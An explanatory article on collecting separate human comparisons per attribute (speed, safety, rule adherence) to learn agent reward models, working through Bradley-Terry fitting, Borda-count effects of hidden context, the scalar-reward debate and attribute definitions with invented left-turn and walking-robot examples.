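# Judging agent behaviour attribute by attribute: collecting separate human comparisons and learning attribute strengths

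## What attribute comparisons are and what they build on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a good reward. A common remedy is to show people pairs of short videos of the agent, usually ask which shows the better behaviour, and train a model on their choices. In attribute comparisons, people answer narrower questions about the same pair, such as in which video the agent moves faster, is safer or follows the rules better. A model trained on these answers gives every behaviour a separate strength on each attribute, and a user can then ask for behaviour with a chosen mix of strengths.

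### Three left turns

Three invented clips each show a car turning left at a crossing. In clip A, the car takes 6 seconds, passes 0.8 m from an oncoming car and stays in its lane. In clip B, it takes 11 seconds, stays 4 m away from the other car and obeys every rule. In clip C, it takes 8 seconds, stays 3 m away and crosses a solid line.

An annotator who compares cars A and B overall gives one answer. Someone late for work might pick A and a nervous passenger might pick B, but either way the dataset gains a single label that doesn't record the reason. Researchers often narrow the choice with a written rule. In *Uni-RLHF*, a platform and collection of datasets for learning from human feedback, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) told annotators of simulated left turns to prefer a car that reaches the finish over one that does not, and a car that stays in bounds and hits nothing over one that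 fails to. If the cars were still tied, annotators were to prefer the one with the higher average speed, though they could answer "equal" when the speeds differed by less than 0.2 m/s. Under this rule A wins, because both cars finish unharmed and A is nearly twice as fast over the same path. The 0.8 m gap does not affect the label.

Comparing clips A and B on three attributes gives three different answers: A is faster, B is safer, and the two are equal on rule adherence if the annotator treats the narrow gap as only a matter of safety. The labels for the three possible pairs of clips are given below, where (1,0) means the first clip wins, (0,1) means the second wins and (0.5,0.5) means "equal".

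| Pair | Overall, by the written rule | Speed | Safety | Rule adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0.5,0.5) |
| A and C | (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| B and C | (0,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,0) |

The overall column is identical to the speed column, at least if crossing a solid line does not count as going out of bounds. Among cars that finish without an accident, the written rule compares only speed. The attribute columns keep the information this rule drops, but they require three answers per pair instead of one. They also don't determine which car people would rather sit in, because somebody must still decide how much speed to give up for how many metres of distance. With attribute comparisons, that decision comes after the labelling.

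### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. In the driving simulator that Yuan and colleagues used, the car observes the road and surrounding traffic every 0.1 seconds, then accelerates, slows down or changes lane. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, so the turn in clip A is a trajectory of 60 steps and the turn in clip B is a trajectory of 110. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, and a clip is the video of a segment that an annotator watches. Each of the three turns is short enough to fit whole in one clip.

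A reward is a number that measures how good a step was. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over a run, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. Researchers call this a scalar reward because everything the designer cares about has to go into one number.

Writing a reward function by hand is harder than it looks. Yuan and colleagues adjusted theirs several times before settling on a sum of eight terms for their driving tasks. The function adds the distance the car travels towards the goal, 20 points for arriving, up to 10 for ending close by, and 0.3 for each step in the lane that leads to the goal. It subtracts 40 for a collision, 6 for leaving the road or lane or driving the wrong way, 1 for each lane change, and 0.3 for every step.

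In the example, a car that stays in the right lane gains 0.3 and loses 0.3 at every step, so taking longer does not lower its total. Cars A and B cover the same distance, reach the same goal and hit nobody. Without discounting, they earn the same total, although one takes almost twice as long and the other comes within a metre of a crash. A designer could add a term for distance to other cars, but would then have to choose its size relative to the other eight terms.

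The alternative is a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict reward. Yuan and colleagues tried both on the left turn. The policy that learned from the hand-written reward succeeded in 53% of runs, and the policy that learned from crowd workers' overall comparisons succeeded in 70%. The hand-written reward did better on their two other driving tasks, and the averages over all three tasks were nearly equal (70% and 71%). These results reasonably support using comparisons to replace the labour of reward design, but they give little reason to expect better driving from comparisons in general.

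### Learning a reward from overall comparisons

The method behind such reward models took its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Earlier researchers had trained systems on people's preferences between behaviours, but in small problems or with hand-coded features. The paper extended the idea to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots. Its system runs three processes at the same time. The policy produces trajectories and trains on the rewards that the reward model predicts. The program picks pairs of trajectory segments and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The reward model adjusts to fit all the person's comparisons so far.

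The person can choose either clip, call the two equally good, or declare them impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and dropped incomparable pairs from the data. An annotator torn between a fast car and a safe one could reasonably call them equally good or impossible to compare.

To get from choices to numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, every item has a hidden positive strength, and people's choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The chance of choosing an item is its share of the two strengths combined. For behaviour, the logarithm of the strength is the sum of the predicted rewards over the segment. Call these sums $R_1$ and $R_2$. Then the chance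 that a person prefers segment 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give a chance of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' points to estimate how often one will beat the other. Because only the gap matters, the choices don't determine the reward's zero point, so Christiano and colleagues fixed it by rescaling the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

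Fitting the model means finding rewards that make the recorded choices likely. With a label $(y_1, y_2)$ for each pair, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all pairs:

$$L = -\sum \left[\, y_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + y_2 \log P(2 \succ 1) \,\right].$$

Suppose the reward model scores clip A 1 point higher than clip B, and so predicts a 73% chance that people choose A. If the annotator chose A, the label is (1,0) and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the label is (0,1), the loss is 1.31, and the next adjustment moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. If the annotator judged the clips equal, the label is (0.5,0.5) and the loss is 0.81. The loss for this label is smallest when the two scores are equal.

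The same number also reflects disagreement between annotators. If seven out of ten prefer A, the best fit is a lead of $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85. The lead is the same whether all ten found A slightly better or seven cared only about speed and three only about distance. Bradley and Terry's formula treats the split as noise around one shared scale of quality, which is questionable for clips like A and B.

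Christiano and colleagues did allow for one kind of noise. They assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random, because people make careless mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, and whole experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had a good hand-written reward.

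The method has changed little since. *RENEW* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts how the world responds to actions, instead of to a reward model, but keeps the pairs of segments, the three possible labels, the Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss.

### From photographs to behaviour

Attribute comparisons have a separate origin, in computer vision. Around 2010, programs that described pictures by attributes mostly gave yes-or-no answers, such as whether a face was smiling. In *Relative Attributes*, Parikh and Grauman (2011) pointed out that many faces fall in between, and that people label those inconsistently. Asking for a score does not help much, because people disagree about what a smile of strength six looks like. They agree more easily on which of two people is smiling more.

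They therefore learned one ranking function for each attribute. Let $x_i$ be a list of numerical features of image $i$. The strength of attribute $m$ in that image is a weighted sum, $w_m^T x_i$, and the task is to find the weights $w_m$. The training data contain ordered pairs, in which image $i$ shows more of the attribute than image $j$, and similar pairs, in which the two show about as much. Ideally the weights would satisfy every pair, but finding those that satisfy as many as possible is computationally intractable, so Parikh and Grauman allowed violations and penalised them:

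$$\min_{w_m} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_m\rVert^2 + C\Big(\sum \xi_{ij}^2 + \sum \gamma_{ij}^2\Big),$$

where $w_m^T(x_i - x_j) \ge 1 - \xi_{ij}$ for ordered pairs and $|w_m^T(x_i - x_j)| \le \gamma_{ij}$ for similar ones. Each $\xi$ measures how far an ordered pair falls short of a clear gap of 1, and each $\gamma$ how far apart two supposedly similar images end up. The constant $C$ sets how heavily such failures weigh against keeping the weights small. No probability appears anywhere, unlike in the Bradley-Terry model, but the ingredients are otherwise familiar: a hidden score, pairs that order it, and an option for "about the same".

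The experiments used 2,688 outdoor scenes and 800 photographs of eight well-known people. Parikh and Grauman labelled the images more coarsely than the method allows. They ranked whole categories, such as the eight people by how much they smile, and applied each ranking to every image in the category. A photograph of a usually solemn person grinning therefore counted as less smiling than one of a usually cheerful person looking solemn. Even so, the program identified kinds of image it knew only from a verbal description, such as "furrier than a giraffe", better with the learned strengths than with yes-or-no attributes.

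*An Intelligent Extraversion Analysis Scheme from Crowd Trajectories for Surveillance* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) took attribute comparisons from still images to movement. It covered only extraversion and did not control any movement. Liu, Yu and colleagues took 1,118 walking paths from 62 crowd videos and had four participants judge which pedestrians moved in a more extraverted way. They then fitted Parikh and Grauman's formula to features such as speed, curvature and distance to neighbours.

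Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) applied attributes to agents in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*. They credit the earlier work on images and name two ways in which behaviour differs. An attribute such as softness of movement may show only over many steps, and the learned strengths have to connect to a reward that an agent can follow. One of their four test tasks was a lane change, with sharpness of steering and distance to the following car as its attributes.

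In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to compare behaviours on each attribute separately. They used the resulting attribute strengths to guide a planner, so that a user could change the request without retraining the agent. Several of the same researchers then included this format in Uni-RLHF as "attribute feedback", one of five kinds of human feedback. The Uni-RLHF paper gives autonomous driving as an example of a task where speed, safety and rule adherence need to be considered together, but its test of attribute feedback used a simulated walking robot, and its driving data consist of overall comparisons.

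In all these projects the researchers chose the attributes. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead let annotators name the attributes in ordinary language.

### The order of the work

For a new task, such as teaching a car to turn left, the steps come in this order:

1. Decide whether to ask annotators for one overall judgement or for several separate ones.
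2. Choose the attributes and define them closely enough that annotators agree on, say, whether the 0.8 m gap in clip A bears on safety, on rule adherence or on both.
3. Collect comparisons of many pairs, with one answer per attribute, and check the labels for carelessness and misunderstanding.
4. Fit a strength model, which maps each trajectory to a list of attribute strengths, usually between 0 and 1. Clip C should land between A and B on speed and on safety, and below both on rule adherence.
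5. Settle how the attributes trade off. The user can give a target vector, meaning the strengths the agent should show, and a mask that marks which attributes matter at all.
6. Produce the behaviour. Guan and colleagues train a reward model that favours trajectories close to the target, and an agent then learns from it. Dong and colleagues generate candidate trajectories, pick the one whose strengths lie nearest the target, carry out its first step and plan again.

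## Whether to ask for one overall judgement or several separate ones

Separate labels take more work, because annotators answer several questions about each pair and somebody has to define the attributes first. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends mostly on why annotators disagree. An overall label loses nearly everything they agree on if they see the same things in the clips but care about them differently. If they see different things, asking more questions may only add to the confusion.

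### A 60/40 split

Suppose 100 people compare clips A and B with no written rule to guide them. Car A turns in 6 seconds and passes 0.8 m from an oncoming car. Car B takes 11 seconds and stays 4 m away. Sixty people put safety first and choose B, and the other 40 choose A. The Bradley-Terry model then gives B a lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

Two nearly identical turns might well produce the same split, because people would be partly guessing, and we couldn't tell that case from this one using only the overall labels.

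If the same 100 people are asked separately which car is faster and which is safer, 95 might call A faster and 95 might call B safer, with the rest misreading the clip or pressing the wrong button. Each gap is then $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, about 2.94, in favour of A on speed and B on safety. The annotators almost all agree on both questions but disagree about how much speed matters compared with safety, and in the overall label that disagreement makes the two large differences almost cancel.

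The overall figure is easy to calculate from the separate ones. If safety has a weight of 57% and speed has a weight of 43%, B leads by $0.57 \times 2.94 - 0.43 \times 2.94$, which is again about 0.41. The separate figures can't be recovered from the overall one, because infinitely many combinations of gaps and weights add up to 0.41.

The difference also affects the labelling budget. One person's answer about speed matches the majority view 95% of the time. To be equally sure which car the majority prefers overall, a researcher would need about 65 people to vote. Even a correct majority verdict leaves 40% of people with a car they didn't choose because, other things being equal, an agent that maximises reward drives like B rather than mixing the two styles in proportion to the votes.

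A weakness of the larger gaps is that a figure of 2.94 measures how many people agree, which is only loosely related to the difference between the cars in metres or seconds. People would probably be just as unanimous that 6 seconds is faster than 9.

### What the fitted reward averages

When annotators have different priorities, a reward model has to average over them somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which average the Bradley-Terry model produces. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the model's input. The annotator's identity is one example, and the criterion the annotator had in mind is another. With hidden context, they proved, the fitted scores put the alternatives in the order of their Borda count, which is an old voting rule. The Borda count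 of a clip $a$ is its average chance of winning against the clips in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who choose $a$ over $b$, and a clip paired with itself counts as 0.5.

This means that the order of two clips can depend on a third. Suppose we replace clip C with an invented clip D, in which the car takes 9 seconds and passes only 0.5 m from the oncoming car. The 60 people who put safety first rank the clips B, A, D, and the 40 who put speed first rank them A, D, B.

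| Clip | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over D | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.6 | (0.5) | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.4 | (0.5) | 0.30 |

Clip A now ranks first, although 60% of people still prefer B to A. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these shares puts A about 0.31 ahead of B, which predicts that 58% of people would choose A over B, when only 40% do. A moves ahead because everyone prefers it to clip D, while the people in a hurry prefer D to B.

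Separate labels avoid this reversal. Everyone ranks the clips A, D, B on speed and B, A, D on safety. As long as annotators agree about an attribute, adding D cannot reverse the order of A and B on it.

The theorem assumes a finite set of alternatives, unlimited comparisons, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that the model can give each alternative any score, with a penalty on the squared scores that guarantees a single best fit. Under these conditions, the theorem determines the order of the scores but not the size of the gaps between them. Real training, such as fitting a neural network to the 2,000 comparisons that Yuan and colleagues collected for each driving task, meets these conditions only loosely. The result is therefore better read as a description of what such training tends towards than as a prediction of what any one network will do.

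One might prefer to rank clips by how much people like them on average rather than by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two orders coincide when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every clip, with no gap around zero in the differences between deviations. Ordinary careless noise might meet this condition, but a dispute over speed and safety does not, because a fast near-miss divides people far more than an uneventful turn does. They also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a choice does not reveal how strongly the person felt.

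That limit applies to attribute comparisons as well. A nervous passenger who marks B as safer has not revealed how much the extra 3.2 m matters to them. But with separate labels, we can ask that question later, of somebody who can answer it.

People can also manipulate the Borda count by answering dishonestly. In the example above, the people who put safety first could return B to first place by falsely choosing D over A. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but users might if their feedback shapes a system they will keep using.

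An experiment with real labels suggests that mixing criteria is harmful in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset of chatbot answer comparisons, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 4% of cases, compared with 52% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25% for a model trained on both with no record of which was which.

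The paper's remedy keeps the single question but predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of one score. Ranking answers by the bottom end of that spread cuts the failure rate from 25% to 13% and lowers accuracy on helpfulness by only two percentage points. This is useful when nobody recorded the criterion behind each judgement. If the criterion was recorded, the paper acknowledges that a developer can train separate models and combine them openly.

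### The case for a single number

These objections apply to letting a crowd with different priorities produce a single number without noticing, not to single numbers as such. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the boldest defence of scalar reward in *Reward is enough*. They proposed that maximising reward is sufficient to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. They recognised that objectives conflict, but argued that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, so a general method for maximising reward would cover these special cases.

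The case for one overall judgement has some force for a car at a crossing. Whatever the car has learned about speed and safety, it must do one thing at each moment, and choosing consistently usually means ranking the options. Attribute methods also rank options by a single number. Dong and colleagues, for example, choose among candidate trajectories by their distance to a target vector.

Vamplew, Smith and ten colleagues, most of whom work on learning with several objectives, replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept that one can always add up objectives with weights, but point out that a weighted sum misses some good compromises. In the left-turn example, speed can be scored from 0 for B's 11 seconds to 1 for A's 6 seconds, and safety from 0 for A's 0.8 m to 1 for B's 4 m. Another car, E, that takes 9 seconds and passes 2.1 m away would score about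 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, A's total is the weight on speed, B's is the weight on safety, and E's is about 0.4. One of the two weights is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects E from these three cars, although someone who wants neither attribute to be terrible would pick it.

Weighted sums find some compromises. Clip C, which scores 0.6 for speed and about 0.7 for safety, beats both A and B under equal weights. But weighted sums miss compromises where the Pareto front curves inwards. The Pareto front is the set of behaviours in which no attribute can be improved without worsening another.

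Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, made the limit exact. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind. Suppose each attribute has its own such reward $R_i$, and somebody has a rule for ranking policies by their expected totals on the attributes. If any single Markovian reward reproduces that ranking, then a weighted sum does:

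$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a).$$

This excludes rules that no weighted sum can reproduce, including several that people would naturally apply to driving. One is strict priority, under which speed matters only when choosing between equally safe policies. Another ranks policies by their worst attribute. A third selects the fastest policy that keeps safety above a set level. Skalse and Abate found exceptions only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the safety level.

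If an agent is judged by its worst attribute and has already gained plenty on speed, it should now work on safety, so the best action depends on what happened earlier. A reward based only on the current step leaves out that history. Skalse and Abate also proved that a Markovian reward cannot generally express risk aversion, such as preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. This counts directly against one item on Silver and colleagues' list.

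How much this matters depends on what it means to express a task, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. Some Markovian reward can always make a particular policy optimal, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state. But they require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in complicated settings rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward must compare imperfect policies properly too. That seems the better standard for driving. In practice, a heavy penalty can come close to strict priority, and Yuan and colleagues attempt this with a hand-written reward that deducts 40 points for a collision. With any finite penalty, though, a large enough gain in speed will still outweigh a small increase in risk.

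The theorem covers rewards for single steps. A score for a whole run can depend on everything that happened in it, as the distance to a target vector does. If the user asks for full speed and full safety, car E is 0.85 from the target and cars A and B are each 1 away, so E ranks first. A single score can therefore rank first the compromise that weighted sums miss, provided the score is not itself a weighted sum.

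### Who combines the attributes, and when

Every method ends in one number or one choice, so in practice the methods differ in when the attributes are combined and who combines them. With a hand-written reward, an engineer sets the weights before training. With free overall comparisons, each annotator weighs the attributes privately, and the fitting procedure then averages the results as described above. With overall comparisons under a written rule, whoever writes the rule decides how to weigh the attributes, and annotators check which clip satisfies it. With attribute comparisons, nobody weighs the attributes until the labels are complete. A user, an operator or a regulator can then set the weights, and can change them without collecting new labels.

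Vamplew and colleagues give ethical and social reasons of this kind, as well as mathematical ones, for keeping objectives separate. They observe that the engineers of a self-driving car are mostly neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road. The people who are responsible need to see what trade-offs are available. After an accident, separate objectives can also help investigators learn which trade-off led to it and what the car would have done under a different one. With a single reward, they can learn little more than that the car's action had the highest expected score.

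The paper does not test these design arguments in an experiment. Leaving the choice to the user is attractive for comfort or style, but a passenger who is late for work shouldn't be able to set the weight on safety to zero. Developers or lawmakers should decide some of the trade-offs, whether people give one overall judgement or several separate ones.

### Ranked rules for driving clips

Yuan and colleagues used overall comparisons for all three of their driving tasks and told annotators how to rank the considerations, even though they give driving as a reason for collecting attribute labels.

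The rule for left turns compared finishing and accidents first and average speed second. The other two tasks took place on a straight three-lane road. In one the car simply had to reach the end of a given lane, and in the other it had to cope with drivers who cut in or braked suddenly. Here the ranking was longer:

1. A car that reaches the end beats one that does not, and a car that stays in bounds without a collision beats one that fails to.
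2. If the average speeds differ by more than 3 m/s, the faster car wins.
3. If one car keeps to the target lane and the other does not, the one that keeps to it wins.
4. Annotators may answer "equal" if the cars spent about the same time in the lane and their speeds differ by less than 0.2 m/s.

The second and third rules together set how much extra speed makes up for a lane violation. A car that strays from its lane wins if it is more than 3 m/s faster, and loses if the advantage is smaller. Someone on the research team chose that threshold and it was built into every label, so anyone who prefers 5 m/s would have to collect the labels again.

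Yuan and colleagues trained policies from these labels, from their hand-written reward, and from scripted labels, which a program generated by using that reward to compare clips. The success rates, averaged over three training runs, were as follows.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Scripted overall labels | Crowd workers' overall labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left turn | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
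| Other cars cutting in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Overall labels worked well here. On average they matched the hand-written reward and beat the scripted labels, mostly because of the left turn. The annotators were crowd workers with no background in robotics. In a trial on the left turn, after they had seen worked examples and the researchers had filtered out unreliable work, they agreed with experts 98% of the time. Agreement that high leaves little hidden context to average over. When everyone accepts the same priorities, or a rule imposes them, one judgement per pair can be enough.

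But the success rate measures only part of what people care about. Yuan and colleagues also measured speed and comfort, where comfort means the absence of jerky movement, and found little difference between the policies. The average speed was 12.2 m/s with crowd labels and 12.4 m/s with the hand-written reward. They describe the policy trained on human feedback as more conservative and more law-abiding, but the speeds only weakly support that, because this policy was about 1 m/s slower on the straight road and slightly faster on the other two tasks. None of these measures includes the distance to other cars, so a policy that turns like car A and one that turns like car B could both count as successes.

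Yuan and colleagues did not train a driving policy from attribute labels, so their results can't show which format is better. Torne and colleagues compared the formats more directly, in robot manipulation, and report a gain over overall comparisons.

### Recovering several preferences from overall labels

A third option is to collect overall labels and use an algorithm to detect differences in annotators' priorities. Two papers from 2026 attempt this for simulated robots and vehicles.

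*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons without knowing who made them. Its program first learns to turn each trajectory into a short list of numbers, without using the labels. For every comparison, it subtracts the loser's list from the winner's. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the few directions along which data vary most, to these differences.

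In the left turn, choosing A contributes an arrow that points towards fast, narrow turns, and choosing B contributes the opposite arrow. Both arrows lie along the same line, so the method keeps both directions of each line it finds. A new user then answers a few comparisons. The method gives more weight to the directions that predict those answers well, and the weighted sum of directions becomes that user's reward.

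In one test on a highway, each simulated user cared about only one thing: speed, the right-hand lane or avoiding collisions. The method predicted 79% of held-out choices, against 70% for a single reward model. In a simulated kitchen where each user wanted one of four chores done, it predicted 72% against 55%.

The policies were much less impressive. In an easier version of the kitchen with two chores, the method predicted 90% of choices, but the robot then did the right chore in only 33% of runs, compared with 27% using a single reward. When the method knew which annotator gave each label, the robot reached 83%. With four chores, the figures were 5% without annotator identities and 66% with them. On the highway, the method's advantage in reward over a single model was far smaller than the variation between runs. Accurate predictions from anonymous labels therefore do not guarantee that an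 agent will behave accordingly. The simulated users were unusually simple, since each cared about exactly one thing, and the researchers had to set the number of directions in advance.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, assume that users' identities are known. Their users mark single segments as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. The algorithm divides users into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their labels, then refitting each model, mainly to its own group's labels. It also gives a small weight to labels from other groups, which stops a small group's model from overfitting its few labels.

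Kim and colleagues tested the method on 30 scripted users, with 50 to 100 labels from each. Policies for three or five groups satisfied users better than one shared policy or 30 individual ones. This held for the average user and for the least satisfied 30%, and mostly held when the researchers corrupted up to 28% of the labels. They have not yet tried the method on labels from real people.

They have a reasonable case for wanting only a few policies, because some robots need approval before use. In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A developer can plausibly test five policies, but a policy that accepts any target vector is much harder to test properly because it can behave in endlessly many ways.

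These methods may be the only choice for a dataset that already exists. For a new one, their drawback is that the directions and groups have no names, which better algorithms may not fix. Someone has to watch clips to find out what a direction means, and a user cannot simply ask for a safer turn. If every fast turn in the data is also a close one, overall labels cannot show whether people who choose such turns like the speed or don't mind the danger. Having annotators compare speed and safety separately at least names both attributes, but an agent trained on the same clips would still have few examples of turns that are both fast and safe.

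### Deciding with a small pilot

A pilot can settle most of this before anyone pays for thousands of labels. Ten people give overall judgements on about 50 pairs of clips, and ten others judge the same pairs on each attribute. Using different people keeps the attribute questions from influencing the overall answers. Researchers can then compare how often people agree.

If about 90% of people agree on the overall judgement, separate labels add little accuracy. A majority of three overall answers will match the wider group's preference 97% of the time, and collecting them takes the same effort as asking for one answer on each of three attributes. Separate labels are still useful if different users will want different behaviour, or if the priorities may change after training. For a fixed task with fixed priorities, such as the left turn under Yuan and colleagues' rule, they are probably a waste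 of money.

The case for separate labels is strong when people disagree overall but agree on the attributes, because higher agreement means fewer answers are needed. For a single pair, it takes about 15 answers to identify the majority's choice with 95% confidence if overall agreement is 70%, and about 65 if it is 60%. Real projects spread their answers over many pairs, so these figures are only a rough guide to the saving. It also helps to check how often the attributes favour different options. If the faster car is nearly always the safer one too, asking about both speed and safety adds little information.

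Where overall labels already exist, researchers can check them with the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues without collecting more. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than from hidden context. In one version of their chatbot experiment, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two mixed together. A low share can mean that annotators are applying different criteria, though it does not identify them.

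People sometimes disagree on the attribute questions too. Half might call car A unsafe because of the 0.8 m gap, while the other half call it safe because nothing happened. More labels of either kind won't resolve the disagreement until somebody defines "safe".

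## Choosing and defining the attributes

Before labelling begins, someone has to choose the attributes, define each one (such as "safe"), and check that annotators will be able to see it in the clips. These decisions are harder to undo than later ones, such as the weight on safety, which a user can change in a moment, because a new definition requires new labels.

### How many attributes

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British public servants on comparing options by several criteria, recommends that a team begin by brainstorming what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one. It also suggests that some members role-play groups the decision affects. At the crossing, a passenger would mention speed and a smooth ride. Someone playing the oncoming driver, or a pedestrian at the kerb, would care more about distance and being able to predict the car's next move.

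The manual recommends then cutting the list to as few criteria as a sound decision allows. This is typically six to twenty, though siting a nuclear waste facility may require more than a hundred. Researchers who train agents use fewer. Dong and colleagues chose two for a one-legged hopping robot, three for a humanoid and five for a two-legged walker, and Guan and colleagues chose two or three for each of their four tasks.

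With 2,000 pairs, each extra attribute adds 2,000 answers. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues recorded, that is less than three hours of work, so labour alone wouldn't rule out a long list. The number of attributes is limited more by the need for annotators to keep every definition in mind and for users to set a target for every attribute they care about. Three or four attributes seem a sensible start for a left turn.

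### What a clip shows and what a computer can measure

Dong and colleagues showed clips of their robots that were about three seconds long. That is enough for a walking robot, which repeats the same movement, but a driving manoeuvre such as a left turn happens only once. Yuan and colleagues cut their driving clips to 50 steps and played them at 15 frames per second. Each step covered 0.1 seconds, so annotators saw 5 seconds of driving in 3.3 seconds of video.

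Clips A, B and C show whole turns. A 50-step segment would omit a second of A's 6-second turn and more than half of B's 11-second turn. If the omitted part includes the moment when the two cars pass, nobody can compare the gaps. Some attributes depend on a single instant. For example, Guan and colleagues define the distance to the following car at the moment the agent starts to change lane, so a clip that begins later can't be used to judge it.

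A simulator can measure many attributes without annotators. Dong and colleagues used scripts to label speed and height, but could not script humanness, which is how closely the robot's movement resembles a person's. They also collected human labels for the measurable attributes, then set one attribute at a time to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and asked other people to sort the three resulting videos. For the walker, people sorted the videos correctly 94% of the time when the system had learned from human labels and 70% when it had learned from scripted ones. The figures were 95% and 85% for the hopping robot, and there was no difference for the humanoid.

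One plausible explanation is that the people who labelled and the people who sorted noticed the same things, such as how quickly the floor pattern moved past, while the script compared metres per second. If so, human labels are the better choice when users should be able to see the difference. Measurements are more suitable when, for example, a car has to respect a speed limit or a minimum distance.

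### "Stronger" does not mean "better"

Dong and colleagues asked annotators, "For each attribute, which side of the video pair shows a stronger performance?" The word "performance" could lead people to pick the better robot, but the researchers wanted to know which one showed more of the attribute. More of an attribute isn't always better. For example, Guan and colleagues include instability among the attributes of a simulated arm that imitates people lifting heavy objects. An animator drawing a frail old man may want a lot of instability, while a factory owner may want none.

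Decision analysts usually settle early whether a higher value on each scale is better or worse. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, calls this the direction of preference. For example, people want more revenue and less cost. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) measures how well connected a site is by its distance to the nearest trunk road, so a higher number is worse. Attribute labels need only record which clip shows more of the attribute, because the user chooses later how much to ask for. "Which clip shows more instability?" is therefore a safer question than one about performance.

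Yuan and colleagues gave annotators nearly the same definitions for the walker as Dong and colleagues did. Their main points are below.

| Attribute | What counts as stronger | Further instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | "The greater the distance moved to the right, the faster the speed" | None |
| Stride | A larger "maximum distance between the agent's feet" | Falling, shaking or standing unsteadily counts as weaker |
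| Leg preference | A walk in which "the left leg drags the right leg" | The reverse counts as weaker; a normal walk on both legs means "equal" |
| Torso height | A higher average position of the torso during the movement | "Equal" if the difference is hard to see |
| Humanness | Greater "similarity between agent behavior and humans" | Falling, shaking or standing unsteadily counts as weaker |

The definition of speed works because the walker's clips all last the same amount of time. It would fail for cars A and B, which cover the same distance in different times.

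Humanness is the only attribute on this list that most users would simply want more of. When Yuan and colleagues trained walkers to move fast, take long strides or hold the torso high, they set the target attribute to 1.0 and the other two to 0.5. They always kept humanness at 1.0 and leg preference at 0.5, since a leg preference of 0 or 1 would mean dragging a leg.

Leg preference runs from right to left with its neutral point in the middle, so annotators can interpret "equal" in two ways. The instruction to answer "equal" describes one robot, but annotators are comparing two. If one robot drags its right leg and the other walks normally, an annotator who thinks of the scale will choose the dragging robot, while one who takes the wording literally may answer "equal". Enough "equal" answers will push the scores of the two walks together.

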